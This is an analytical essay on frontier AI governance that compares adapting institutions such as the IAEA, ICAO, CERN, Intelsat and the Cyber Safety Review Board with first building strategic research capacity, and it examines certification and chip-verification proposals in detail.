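# Governing AI with adapted institutional designs, or building strategic research capacity first

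## The question and its background

For several years governments, companies and researchers have proposed rules for the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Many proposals adapt an existing institution, such as the agency that inspects nuclear plants, the bodies that set safety standards for aircraft and ships, or the task force that presses countries to police money laundering. Critics reply that nobody yet understands competition in AI development well enough to choose a design, and that money and talent should go first into studying that competition.

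Scott Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, contrasts the two strategies. Wallsten, who heads the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, argues for founding an independent research institution before anyone settles on a lasting design. He lists several ways he might be wrong, one of which is that recombining familiar institutional patterns could be enough. If so, he writes, his proposal is "not merely premature but misdirected", and the effort should go into carrying out known designs better. His reply depends on a single premise, that the strategic dynamics of AI development are too poorly understood for anyone to know which patterns to adapt, or how, and he admits that this premise is contestable.

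Wallsten groups three things together as the "adaptation camp" he opposes: a plan by twelve authors for an international body that certifies countries' AI oversight, a study by Mauricio Baker of the lessons of nuclear inspections for AI treaties, and the aviation-style safety testing that national AI institutes have begun, for which he names no author. These people did not write as a group, so it is worth checking whether they hold the view his argument depends on.

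Proposals for adapted institutions mostly don't say explicitly that institutions should come before research. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), the certification plan, does not claim this in its summary or recommendations. It makes the regime depend on "sufficient international consensus" about minimum standards, and calls for regulators, scientists and companies to work towards that consensus. The only step it treats as urgent is for states to agree on the structure of the regime, as distinct from its standards, within six months of a global summit. A shorter summary, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack), adds that "very partial" agreement among a few major players would be enough to begin.

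Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, calls for research on methods for checking AI chips without exposing secrets and, alongside it, an "initial, incomplete verification system" that states can extend later. This research is largely technical, and the study doesn't address whether an AI treaty would be a good idea. These authors share with Wallsten's adaptation camp the view that people know enough to start building institutions, which is a weaker claim than "institutions first".

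### Frontier AI, and the limit of the dispute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of developing them. A general-purpose system can draft a letter, write a computer program and summarise a chemistry paper without being rebuilt for each task. Trager and colleagues instead define frontier AI as broadly trained models capable enough to threaten public safety. Under their definition, a dangerous model still counts after more capable models appear.

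Private companies do most of this work, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Trager and colleagues reproduce a count for 2022 in which the United States produced 16 significant machine-learning systems, the United Kingdom 8 and China 3. In 2026 Wallsten also pointed to the Chinese start-ups behind DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, to Mistral in France and to Falcon in the United Arab Emirates. Training a frontier system still takes a great deal of money and specialised hardware, but running one costs far less, so many more people can use such a system than can build one.

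A country therefore has more trouble regulating AI development alone than regulating most uses. When a hospital buys an AI tool that reads X-rays, the patient, the hospital and the regulator are all in one country, and its law on medical devices and negligence applies whoever made the tool. But suppose the government of the country where the underlying model was developed wants its developers to spend months on safety tests before they train a larger one, while rivals abroad face no such rule. The government fears losing its lead and loosens the requirement, other governments reason the same way, and the result is what Trager and colleagues call a "race to the bottom" on regulatory standards. Meanwhile, the risk spreads to people who had no say, because a finished model is a digital file that someone can copy, steal or reach over the internet. Waiting to regulate until people use the model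 does not solve this, since containing a trained model is harder than setting conditions on its training.

Wallsten accepts this division. He supports adaptation for uses of AI and objects to it only for frontier development. He thinks that deepfakes, algorithmic discrimination, the safety of medical AI and liability in particular industries do not require new strategic research. Existing frameworks for medicines, financial products, vehicles and consumer safety could, in his view, be adapted to handle much of that work. He makes the same distinction in a companion post, *The Administration Is Already Governing AI Development*, where he writes that the White House's framework covers the questions for which tools already exist, while on the harder ones "we are flying blind".

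The distinction between development and use is not entirely clear. A phishing campaign against people in another country is a use that crosses borders, and Trager and colleagues think regulation may have to cover both development and deployment. But Wallsten's point about X-rays does not depend on his claims about development.

### Patterns, adaptation and strategy

An institutional design is the set of rules, bodies, powers and incentives an institution uses to do its job. A design that recurs across fields is an institutional pattern. In one familiar pattern, an outsider periodically inspects a restaurant kitchen, a lift or a car, and the owner loses the right to operate it if it fails.

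Adaptation means taking a known pattern and changing some of its parts to suit a new problem. For example, a school that adapts the public library's lending system, rather than copying it whole, might keep the due dates but drop the fines because its pupils have no money.

Strategic dynamics are the ways the choices of competing developers and states affect one another, and therefore how each responds to a new rule or institution. Ten bakeries on a street might all prefer to close on Sundays, yet none will close while the others stay open. A Sunday closing rule would solve this, but if the far side of the street belongs to another town, where the rule doesn't apply, customers will just cross the road.

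Strategic research is the study of such dynamics and of which interventions help or harm. For the bakeries, it would mean finding out, before the council votes, what happened in other towns with a closing rule and whether the bakers across the road would join. Testing AI models is a separate job, like checking that the bread is safe to eat, and so is technical safety research, which is like designing a safer oven. Wallsten's institution would do neither, because its questions concern "actors, incentives, and institutions" and can be answered without access to anyone's model.

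The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* uses a broader term, "strategic parameters", for the features of the world that determine which interventions are appropriate or viable. These include the pace and direction of the technology, who is likely to build it, and the conditions under which governance could work. The review distinguishes between research that clarifies the problem, research that identifies options, and work that prescribes policy. In these terms, Wallsten wants much more work on clarifying the problem before policy is prescribed, whereas Trager and colleagues think the problem is clear enough to prescribe policy now.

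### Which design, when, and who finds out

Three questions are easy to confuse here: which design suits frontier AI, when to adopt it, and who should investigate.

The answers can come apart. Someone could be sure that certification is the right design and still want to wait until more states are willing to join. Someone else could have no idea which design is best and want to adopt one this year anyway, on the view that a poor start beats none. And a third person could agree with every word Wallsten writes about ignorance but give the money to existing university centres. (Wallsten considers that option and turns it down: he thinks those centres do valuable work, but on short grants and with different missions.)

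Trager and colleagues propose a specific design, which ties a country's access to AI markets to the quality of its oversight. They set a deadline for the structure but none for the standards, and they suggest that a core group of experts and state representatives work out the details. Wallsten leaves open both the design and whether to govern at all, writing that for AI development "we don't yet know what, if anything, to govern". He would put research first, but keep stopgaps such as export controls on chips in place while it goes on. He is most definite about who should do the work, which he would give to a new institution.

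This makes his concession a little too generous. Even if the adapters are right that known patterns are enough, somebody still has to work out which parts to change. That is partly strategic research, though it may need only a small team and a few months. Showing that the strategic dynamics are poorly understood also doesn't show that a new body should study them.

### The two arguments

Put as premises, the case for adaptation goes like this:

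- A1. The tasks of governing frontier AI recur from other fields.
- A2. A design that worked elsewhere carries over if its enabling conditions hold, that is, the circumstances it relied on where it worked.
- A3. For frontier AI those conditions hold, or people can create them.
- A4. If an adapted design turns out to contain mistakes, the people running it can correct them in operation.
- Therefore, adapting a known design now is the better strategy.

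Several papers support the claim that the tasks recur. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) compares setting AI standards to the work of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering. Both bodies also monitor whether countries adopt good regulation, as does the International Maritime Organization (IMO). The paper also suggests that inspecting large data centres would partly resemble the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars also draw on climate science panels, physics laboratories and health partnerships, and that several proposals combine parts of different bodies. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) again uses ICAO and the IMO as models because they combine common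 standards with oversight, incident investigation and audits. These comparisons suggest that the tasks are similar. A2 and A3 address whether anyone can carry them out for AI.

Baker offers a careful argument of that kind. For each likely obstacle to checking AI chips, Baker looks for a nuclear verification system that faced a similar or greater difficulty and that states still adopted successfully. For instance, governments may be reluctant to disclose where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The argument depends heavily on the second half of A3, about creating the conditions. Secure, affordable methods for inspecting chips still needed development when Baker wrote, and Baker grants that states are probably less willing to accept costly verification for AI than they were for nuclear weapons. *Hardware-Level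 Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more cautious. It draws lessons from several existing regimes but finds "significant limitations" in each analogy.

Nuclear inspection partly supports A4 on correcting mistakes in operation. The inspectors' powers grew after 1991, when it emerged that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme in buildings next to the ones they were visiting. But the changes that national legislatures had to ratify took years longer than the rest, and fewer states have accepted them.

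The case for research first has the same number of steps:

- R1. The right design depends on the strategic dynamics of AI development.
- R2. Nobody yet understands those dynamics well enough to choose.
- R3. Research can uncover them.
- R4. It can do so in time, and at less cost than a wrong design would impose.
- Therefore, building strategic research capacity should come first, meaning the people, organisations, methods and standing needed to do such research and have it used.

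Wallsten supports R1 with examples of sensible-looking rules that can backfire. Export controls can speed up chip-making in the country they target, safety requirements can leave development to a few large firms, and liability rules can drive it offshore. Whether a given rule has these effects depends on how the other players respond. For R2, he points to formal models of AI races that lack empirical grounding, and notes that almost no studies have examined whether any summit or code of conduct changed what developers did.

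His evidence for R3 is historical. Over about fifteen years, researchers at and around the RAND Corporation, an American institute founded after the Second World War, worked out the ideas of deterrence and crisis stability. He thinks these ideas made nuclear agreements possible, but concedes that nobody can know whether they would have emerged without RAND.

R4 looks like the hardest premise to defend. Wallsten compares a budget of about $12 million a year with the possibly much larger cost of lacking the analysis five or ten years from now, but the delay matters more than the budget. He wants a research programme lasting a decade or more, yet he himself cites a model by the political economist Steven Callander in which an industry gains political power while policymakers are still learning, leaving less opportunity for effective rules. Wallsten also sees a danger in regulating too early,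 because in a fast-moving field investment and talent organise themselves around a premature rule, which becomes very hard to undo. The choice of strategy depends a good deal on whether the industry's influence or a bad rule would become entrenched faster.

The two lists conflict in fewer places than one might expect. An adapter can accept R1, since how rivals respond to a rule is one of the conditions a design relies on. The conflict begins with R2. If nobody understands those responses, nobody has grounds to assert A3, although it might still be true. An adapter can answer that running an imperfect institution is a way to learn how rivals respond, but this answer depends on A4. If operators can correct a misfit design without much effort or expense, ignorance at the start does little harm. If they can't, the case for studying first is much stronger, provided the study finishes in time.

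Both arguments could also fail, if known designs don't fit and research doesn't produce a better one in time. Wallsten takes this possibility seriously. AI may turn out to resemble the internet, where standards bodies, market competition, norms and patchwork regulation produced what order there is, and where democracies have spent two decades trying to repair the failures.

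## What it means to adapt an institutional design

To test the premises that governance tasks recur across fields (A1) and that a design carries over where its enabling conditions hold (A2), we have to separate a design's function, form and enabling conditions. The function is what the design does, and the form is the bodies and rules through which people do it.

The function of a deposit scheme for glass bottles is to get the empties back. Its form is a small charge at the till, a machine in the shop and a refund, and it relies on customers coming back to the shop. If a holiday island copies the scheme unchanged, visitors will fly home without claiming their deposits. If the island moves the machines to the airport, it has adapted the scheme by changing the form to make up for a missing condition. If it pays the refund to hotel cleaners, who already sort the rubbish, it has recombined parts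 of two schemes.

In *Foundations for the future*, Stix (2021) makes a similar division for AI institutions, separating purpose, geography (who belongs and where the rules apply) and capacity (staff and infrastructure). Purpose is close to function, while geography and capacity are parts of form. Her scheme has no separate category for enabling conditions, which cause most of the problems in the cases below.

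Adapting a design also differs from refitting an organisation: founding a new AI body modelled on ICAO adapts ICAO's design, while asking ICAO itself to take on AI refits the organisation. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos make this distinction in the Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* (2023), a review that concentrates on new bodies. Many proposals for new bodies combine elements of several designs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines national rules with an inspection agency, a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies.

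### Seven patterns and what they relied on

The table lists seven patterns that people have proposed for AI. Each relied on several conditions, and the last column gives the one that seems to have mattered most.

| Pattern | Function | Condition it most relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Assess the published science for governments without prescribing policy | Plentiful data and years of earlier international assessments |
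| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Check that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons | Material that inspectors can measure and count |
| ICAO | Set safety standards for international aviation and audit states' oversight | States' control over who enters their airspace |
| CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Build and run shared machines for basic research | Machines too expensive for any one member |
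| Intelsat, the satellite organisation | Build and run one communications network for many countries | A leading country that needed partners abroad |
| Drug licensing | Keep a medicine off the market until its maker shows that it is safe and works | A product that stays the same after the trials |
| Accident investigation | Find out why an accident happened and recommend changes | Investigators' legal right to the evidence |

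Finding a precedent for an AI proposal is easy. Maas and Villalobos sorted 49 proposals into seven models, ranging from scientific consensus-building to the distribution of benefits, and listed 35 familiar examples of those models. This supports A1 only weakly because a function such as "build scientific consensus" is broad enough to recur almost anywhere.

A more exact description of the task shows the differences. Governments created the IPCC after almost two decades of international scientific assessments, and climate researchers had rich data and well-understood mechanisms. Researchers who study the effects of digital technologies often can't get the data because companies hold it, and experts disagree more about some AI risks than climate scientists did about warming. The United Nations has still set up a scientific panel on AI modeled on the IPCC. A looser description of the task makes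 A1 easier to defend but A2 harder, because it leaves out the circumstances that made the old body work.

States founded ICAO, CERN, the IAEA and Intelsat within twenty years of the end of the Second World War, when they were willing to create organisations by treaty. The table omits this condition because it applied to several rows. Maas and Villalobos warn that people who use such old examples often underestimate how much has changed. States now tend to extend existing norms or bodies, and the United States increasingly prefers non-binding agreements to treaties.

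### "CERN for AI"

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 to do physics that none of them could afford alone, and to stop their scientists leaving for America. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) traces the call for a CERN for AI to one person, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. He wanted well-funded basic research by people from many disciplines, with results shared around the world, which is recognisably CERN's function.

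People have since used the name for other proposals. A 2025 catalogue by Kevin Kohler of the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance lists fourteen of them in four clusters, according to Wallsten. In a summary drafted with an AI model, a commenter on the LessWrong post *A CERN for AI is a distraction* gives the four meanings as a public counterweight to commercial laboratories, an international institute that tests models, a way to keep Europe competitive in computing, and a joint project to build frontier models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) instead divides the idea by technical aim: computing power for any large research project, frontier training, AI for public goods such as clean energy, or research on safety and control.

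Most of these functions are not CERN's, so perhaps the proposals borrow its form. Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, list what they think made CERN succeed:

- a founding treaty between governments
- independence from industry and from any single state, with public money only
- a governing body with one scientific and one political delegate per country
- stable funding over decades
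- a single main site
- scientists who come for a while and then take what they learned home

Hoos is chair and Irgens vice-chair of a network of European AI laboratories that wants such a centre, so they have a stake in a strict definition. But it is hard to dispute their complaint that the European Commission's "AI gigafactories", a series of supercomputers across Europe, have little in common with this list.

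Other versions keep one or two of CERN's features. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* (2025) puts the cost at €30–35 billion over three years. It takes its structure from ARPA, the American defence research agency that funds risky projects, and from the EU's Joint Undertakings, which are usually partnerships with industry and so hard to reconcile with purely public funding. The same think tank's *RAISE the bar* keeps the central site and again adds an ARPA-like structure, but with security rules and tiered access to research, whereas CERN is known for openness. Scientific advisers to the Commission preferred a distributed institute. Hoos objected that officials could create one by relabelling existing programmes, while a Commission source told Science|Business that member states would struggle to agree on a single location. CERN's founders chose Switzerland partly because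 it was neutral, and Swissinfo reports that Switzerland might now be left outside the EU's version.

The enabling condition partly holds. Few European governments could pay for frontier training alone, so they have a reason to pool money. But particle physicists had no commercial laboratories offering them bigger machines. In the week before the Centre for Future Generations published its plan, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced a venture to put $100 billion into American data centres. A public AI laboratory would compete with such companies for engineers. Governments have even less reason to pool money for an institute that only tests models, since Britain set up its own with £100 million.

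The fourteen proposals, then, still borrow mainly the idea of public money on a scale that no single participant would provide. CERN's record is little evidence of whether any particular design would achieve that ambition. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, sets out his own version in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* but says he may drop the term "CERN for AI", because different choices under the same name could lead to very different outcomes. Wright, in a student project called *CERN to CERN for AI mechanism mapping*, warned that the comparison could give people a false sense of knowing how to build such a body.

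### Intelsat

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar make a more specific comparison in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that matches people at most intellectual work. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that CERN and the Manhattan Project are poor models for several countries building AGI together, because people would use AGI mainly for commerce rather than for physics or war. They propose also looking at Intelsat, which built and owned the first global system of communications satellites.

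The United States led the field and could have gone ahead alone, but in 1964 it signed interim agreements with ten other countries. Members voted roughly in proportion to their investment, so the American member, a company called Comsat, had a majority. Comsat also managed the system. Permanent agreements followed in 1973 and reduced American control. By then the network had carried the 1969 moon landing to televisions around the world. The Soviet Union stayed out and founded a rival organisation.

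The design borrowed from Intelsat has weighted votes, provisional rules that members replace later, and a leading state that gives up some control in return for partners. MacAskill and Hadshar claim only that Intelsat is a proof of concept, and one case is enough to support that claim.

It is less clear whether AI meets the enabling condition, which for Intelsat was that the Americans and Europeans needed each other. A satellite link needs a ground station at each end, so the Americans could not sell transatlantic calls without Europeans to receive them, and the Europeans had no rockets that could launch such satellites. But a company that has trained a model in Texas can serve customers in Lyon without the French government building anything. The United States still depends on others for hardware, since a Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips and a Taiwanese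 company makes most of those chips. This gives a few allies something to bargain with, but most of Intelsat's later members would have nothing comparable. An Intelsat for AI therefore looks plausible for a small group of chip-making countries, but much less so for the world.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The sharpest test of A2 among these cases is the Cyber Safety Review Board, a transfer that was actually carried out. In 2021 President Biden ordered the creation of a board to investigate serious cyber incidents, modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022. The new board had the same function as the NTSB, to establish what went wrong and recommend changes, but its form differed in almost every feature that gives the NTSB its authority.

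Congress made the NTSB independent of the Department of Transportation in 1974 so it could criticise the department's regulators. It has a staff of about 400 and five full-time members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for fixed terms. It can compel people to hand over evidence, and it must by law investigate every civil aviation accident in the country. The cyber board had about fifteen part-time members. Some were officials of the agencies that defend government networks, and others worked for companies that sell security products, such as Google and Palo Alto Networks. The Department of Homeland Security supplied its chair and staff. The board had no power to demand documents. The administration asked Congress in 2023 to give it a limited power to do so, but Congress didn't.

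These differences soon mattered. Biden ordered the board to begin with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian hackers entered federal agencies' networks through a software update. That review would have had to examine the government's own defences. The board instead began with a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software. It published that report in July 2022 and another in 2023 on Lapsus$, a loose group of mostly young hackers.

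The third review is the best evidence in the board's favor. It examined how hackers linked to China had read the email of senior American officials through Microsoft's cloud service. In its 2024 report, the board found that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and called the company's security culture inadequate. The board could produce a severe report without legal powers, at least when the company under review chose to answer its questions, as Microsoft did.

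In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, which stopped the board's investigation of Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. A law setting up the board would have made this harder, though it would not have guaranteed the members' jobs. The president removed one of the NTSB's members later that year, but the NTSB went on investigating crashes.

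The board's founders copied the function of accident investigation but left out the legal independence, the power to obtain evidence and the permanent staff, so the experiment is only weak evidence against using the full design for software. Anyone proposing an investigation board for AI incidents should say which of these three parts it would have.

### Evidence from other transfers

The broadest statistical evidence on borrowed institutions comes from law. *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2003), by Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-François Richard, compared 49 countries. Some had developed their own legal systems, while others had received them through colonisation, conquest or imitation. The study sorted the receiving countries by whether they had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or had a population already familiar with its principles.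 It measured how well law worked in practice by combining ratings of the courts, corruption, the rule of law, and the risks that a government would seize property or break contracts.

How a country received its law explained more of the differences in the strength of legal institutions than whether that law was English, French, German or Scandinavian. Countries that neither adapted the foreign law they received nor knew it beforehand had weaker legal institutions, and were poorer partly as a result. The suggested explanation is that people use law they understand and find helpful, which gives judges and lawyers reasons to maintain and improve it.

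This supports adaptation over copying, but a national legal system is very different from an AI regulator. A legal system governs millions of people and takes generations to settle, whereas a frontier AI regulator would deal with a handful of companies and might have to work within a few years. Some of the apparent benefit of adaptation may also come from able officials, since a country that has them is more likely both to adapt foreign law well and to have good courts a century later. The mechanism probably applies to AI better than the study's numerical estimates do. For example, a safety audit that developers find useless or don't understand will have few defenders when it becomes inconvenient.

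In *Building State Capability* (2017), Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock describe a related failure they call isomorphic mimicry, by analogy with harmless snakes that have the colouring of venomous ones. A government creates an agency with the same organisation chart and laws as a successful foreign one, and donors reward it for the resemblance even though the agency doesn't do the work.

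One of their illustrations is an experiment by Alberto Chong and colleagues, who posted ten letters to each of 159 countries, addressed to businesses that didn't exist. An international rule requires post offices to return such letters. About 60 per cent came back, taking over six months on average. All the countries had accepted the rule, but some returned all ten letters and others none.

The experiment covers a routine service, and it shows that an institution's form may not match its function, but not how often this happens. Still, the mechanism has a clear counterpart in AI, where outsiders can easily see that a country has opened a testing institute or that a company has published a safety policy, but have much more trouble finding out whether either changed a decision. Wallsten cites a synthesis of research on institutional reform by the economist Mary Shirley, which similarly concludes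 that incentives, the capacity to monitor and conflicts over who gains determine what an institution does, regardless of its charter.

### Do analogies decide the question in advance?

In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (2023), Maas collects 55 analogies for AI and argues that they need scrutiny because each directs attention to some problems and remedies and away from others. People who call AI a product turn to product safety law, which may miss risks that arise while a developer is still building the system. Likewise, proposing an IAEA or a CERN for AI suggests which of AI's problems need international action, and that a new organisation is feasible.

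The size of this effect is uncertain. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people read about crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Those who read about a virus leaned more towards public-health measures, but most of them still chose law and order. Maas wants people to notice when they are using an analogy and to consider others. He does not want to ban analogies, and doubts that a ban is possible.

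An adapter can reply that comparing functions doesn't require the technologies to be alike. *Analysis of key AI analogies*, a forum post, points out that no precedent matches AI on more than fifty features relevant to governance. That is surely true, but a transfer needs a match only on the few features that the old design relied on. Aviation-style certification doesn't require models to resemble aeroplanes, and arms control inspection requires chips to resemble plutonium only in that inspectors can find and count them.

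Wallsten himself relies on this reply. He says that his comparison with the RAND Corporation concerns how people built new ideas for a new strategic problem, not whether AI is as dangerous as the bomb. He acknowledges that RAND's theorists had two main rivals to think about, with roughly observable weapons, and that AI offers neither simplification. He looks to the Santa Fe Institute, an independent research centre in New Mexico, for the form of his institute. His alternative to adapting known designs is therefore partly an adapted design, and A2 applies to it too.

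The reply works only if the description of the function contains no hidden assumptions. Describing the function of drug licensing as "testing before release" assumes that the danger starts at release. That assumption is false for a model that someone could steal from the developer's servers, or that causes harm while its developers are using it.

### A test for a transfer

These cases suggest a stricter version of A2. Enabling conditions have to hold, and the people making the transfer also have to bring across the parts of the form that did the work. Anyone who proposes a borrowed design for frontier AI should be able to answer five questions:

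1. What would the new body do, in terms exact enough that an outsider could tell if it failed?
2. What let the original do this, and did similar bodies fail where that was missing?
3. Does the same circumstance hold for frontier AI? If not, what in the proposal makes up for it?
4. Which parts of the original has the proposal left out, and what were they for?
5. Why would developers and states use the new body or obey it once that became costly?

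Some of the answers are in the old institution's records. Biden's advisers could have learned from the NTSB's history why Congress made it independent, without any theory of competition in AI. But how rivals respond determines whether something can replace a missing condition, and whether developers will comply when doing so means losing their lead. Those questions return us to the dispute over R2.

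## Two proposals examined: certification and verification

Premise A3 is that the conditions a borrowed design relied on exist for frontier AI, or that people can create them. Two proposals are detailed enough to check this: the certification plan by Trager and colleagues, and Baker's plan for inspecting AI chips, which is based on nuclear arms control. No government has built either. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) took up the same problem as Baker two years later.

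### How three international bodies audit states

A passenger flying from Nairobi to London depends on Kenyan safety inspectors. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits the Kenyan aviation authority rather than inspecting aircraft or airlines itself. It checks whether the authority has the laws, staff and procedures to inspect them, and publishes how far Kenya meets its standards.

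ICAO can't punish a country that falls short of its standards, but other countries can. The American regulator may bar a country's airlines from the United States if the country's oversight falls below ICAO standards, and China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet those standards. When the American regulator downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines kept their existing American routes but couldn't add new ones until Mexico regained its rating in September 2023.

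Shipping works in much the same way. The IMO audits its member states, and when one fails, foreign ports may detain its ships or turn them away. The FATF also checks whether a country's laws work in practice. Its evaluators score each country on eleven outcomes, and it puts weak performers on a public grey or black list. Foreign banks then examine customers from those countries more closely.

Trager and colleagues point to the record of these bodies. Aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. The share of countries complying with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. But aircraft improved enormously over those 75 years, and ICAO began its audit programme only in 1999, so the accident figures are weak evidence about the effect of audits. The financial figures measure compliance with rules,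 and Trager and colleagues accept that it is hard to tell how much money criminals still launder. The compliance figures are better evidence that countries will change their laws to keep access to a market.

### From standard to trade ban

The new body would be an International AI Organization, and the scheme would run in four steps:

1. **Standard.** The organisation and national regulators agree on minimum rules for overseeing AI. In one version, each country would license training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, the companies that carry out large runs, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
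2. **Audit.** Auditors examine the country's laws and its regulator's ability to enforce them. A country without the staff to monitor its own companies could ask the organisation to do it.
3. **Certificate.** The organisation certifies the whole country, and doesn't certify companies or models.
4. **Trade consequence.** Certified countries refuse products that contain AI from uncertified ones, and can also refuse to sell them chips.

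A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips running at about 40 per cent of their top speed would perform 10^24 operations in roughly a month.

Suppose Norland, a mid-sized country with cheap electricity, has a company that rents 20,000 chips to foreign developers. Auditors find that Norland's regulator licensed four large training runs without reading the safety evaluations, because it employs only two engineers and the company is the country's biggest taxpayer. The organisation gives Norland a year to fix this, but Norland does nothing and loses its certificate.

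Chip makers in certified countries stop shipping to Norland, so the company can't replace its hardware. Its customers leave because no certified country will admit a product built on a model trained in Norland. A Norland firm that makes scheduling software for hospitals loses its export market on the same day, though it did nothing wrong. Both firms now press the government to act, and Norland hires more engineers.

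France might prefer to keep buying from Norland. Under a stricter option in the proposal, however, a country must enforce the trade ban to keep its own certificate, so France would put its own exports at risk by doing so. Countries would then need political will to let a rule-breaker off, whereas they usually need it to punish one. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if one or two of the largest markets left, others might follow and the strict version could collapse.

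Some products would also get past the trade ban. A customs officer can read the registration on an aircraft but can't see that the voice assistant in an imported car runs on a Norland model. Timber certifiers handle a similar problem with paperwork that follows the wood from forest to shop, and digital marks could serve that purpose for models. Chips can be smuggled too. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. Norland could also download a model released by someone else. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, found in October 2025 that the best downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average.

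Wallsten expects tools that restrict access to fail at once or to erode under constant pressure. He may well be right about a country that only wants to use AI, because it could use leaked models. But a downloaded model wouldn't bring back Norland's foreign customers, so the scheme would keep much of its influence over a country that depends on selling AI or computing power.

### Who would exclude a leading power?

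If the United States lost its certificate, the countries that were supposed to shut it out would lose access to most of the leading AI companies and to the designer of most of the chips. China makes fewer things that other countries can't replace, but it is a very large market and could retaliate.

The existing bodies have not solved this problem. In 2016 FATF evaluators gave the United States the lowest possible rating for transparency about who owns companies, but FATF did not put the country on its grey list. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but its members have not agreed to put Russia on its grey list or its black list.

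The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is one encouraging precedent. In March 2019, after two of the aircraft had crashed within five months, China grounded the model and Europe followed, while the American regulator still considered it safe. The United States grounded it the day after Europe did. So governments will sometimes refuse a leading power's product when the danger is plain and they can buy from someone else. But none of them declared American aviation oversight unfit, which is what withdrawing a certificate would mean.

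Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the interests of the permanent members of the UN Security Council largely coincide in aviation and civil nuclear power but partly diverge on AI. One remedy they propose is to reserve board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. That might persuade those states to join, but it would also give them influence over the body that audits them. Wallsten notes that the American president has called for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance and that China has proposed its own AI cooperation organisation. Two rival groups of states, each certifying its own members, are at least as likely to form as a single group.

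Certification could not make a leading power regulate its companies. But if the leading powers regulated them for their own reasons, certification could still be useful, because it would stop those companies from moving their training runs to a country like Norland.

### State and military projects

The certification scheme covers all AI except what a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. Trager and colleagues exclude these systems because, they argue, arms control is slow and companies do most AI development. In 2022 American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, while the federal government invested about $3 billion. Trager and colleagues also hope that civilian rules will serve as a trial run for military ones.

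Aviation has the same gap, since the treaty behind ICAO doesn't apply to military, customs or police aircraft. The gap matters less in aviation because a badly run air force mostly endangers its own crews. A frontier model that an army trains without safety tests is as easy to steal as any other, and it gives rival states a reason to hurry. A government that disliked the standard could also exempt a company's project from the scheme by bringing it under its own authority.

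National laws contain similar exemptions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that exemptions for defence and national security recur across its sample, most clearly in the EU's AI Act. Governments often don't publish the rules that apply in those areas, so an outside auditor can't tell whether a rule is secret or doesn't exist.

| Condition for certification | Status | Reason |
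|---|---|---|
| A market that states can't easily do without | Present for most states | A few countries control advanced chips and the largest markets |
| Leading powers that accept audits and would exclude one another | Absent | Their interests diverge, and the older bodies haven't managed it |
| Agreed minimum standards | Absent | Trager and colleagues make the scheme wait for them |
| National regulators able to enforce the standards | Unknown | Trager and colleagues presumed in 2023 that these would emerge |
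| Goods whose origin officials can trace | Unknown | Marking methods exist, but a model inside another product is hard to see |
| Danger that comes mainly from civilian projects | Unknown | Companies lead today, but governments could take projects over |

### Counting plutonium and counting chips

Verification doesn't require anyone to exclude a leading power. Two rivals can check each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did, and if one cheats, the other stops complying.

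Nuclear inspectors count physical things. A state declares how much uranium and plutonium it holds and where. Inspectors measure the material, seal containers, install cameras and compare their totals with the state's accounts. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so a plant that can't account for that much has to explain the gap. Under missile treaties, inspectors count missiles and launchers. For bans on nuclear tests, an international network of about 300 stations monitors for explosions, and it detected all six of North Korea's known tests.

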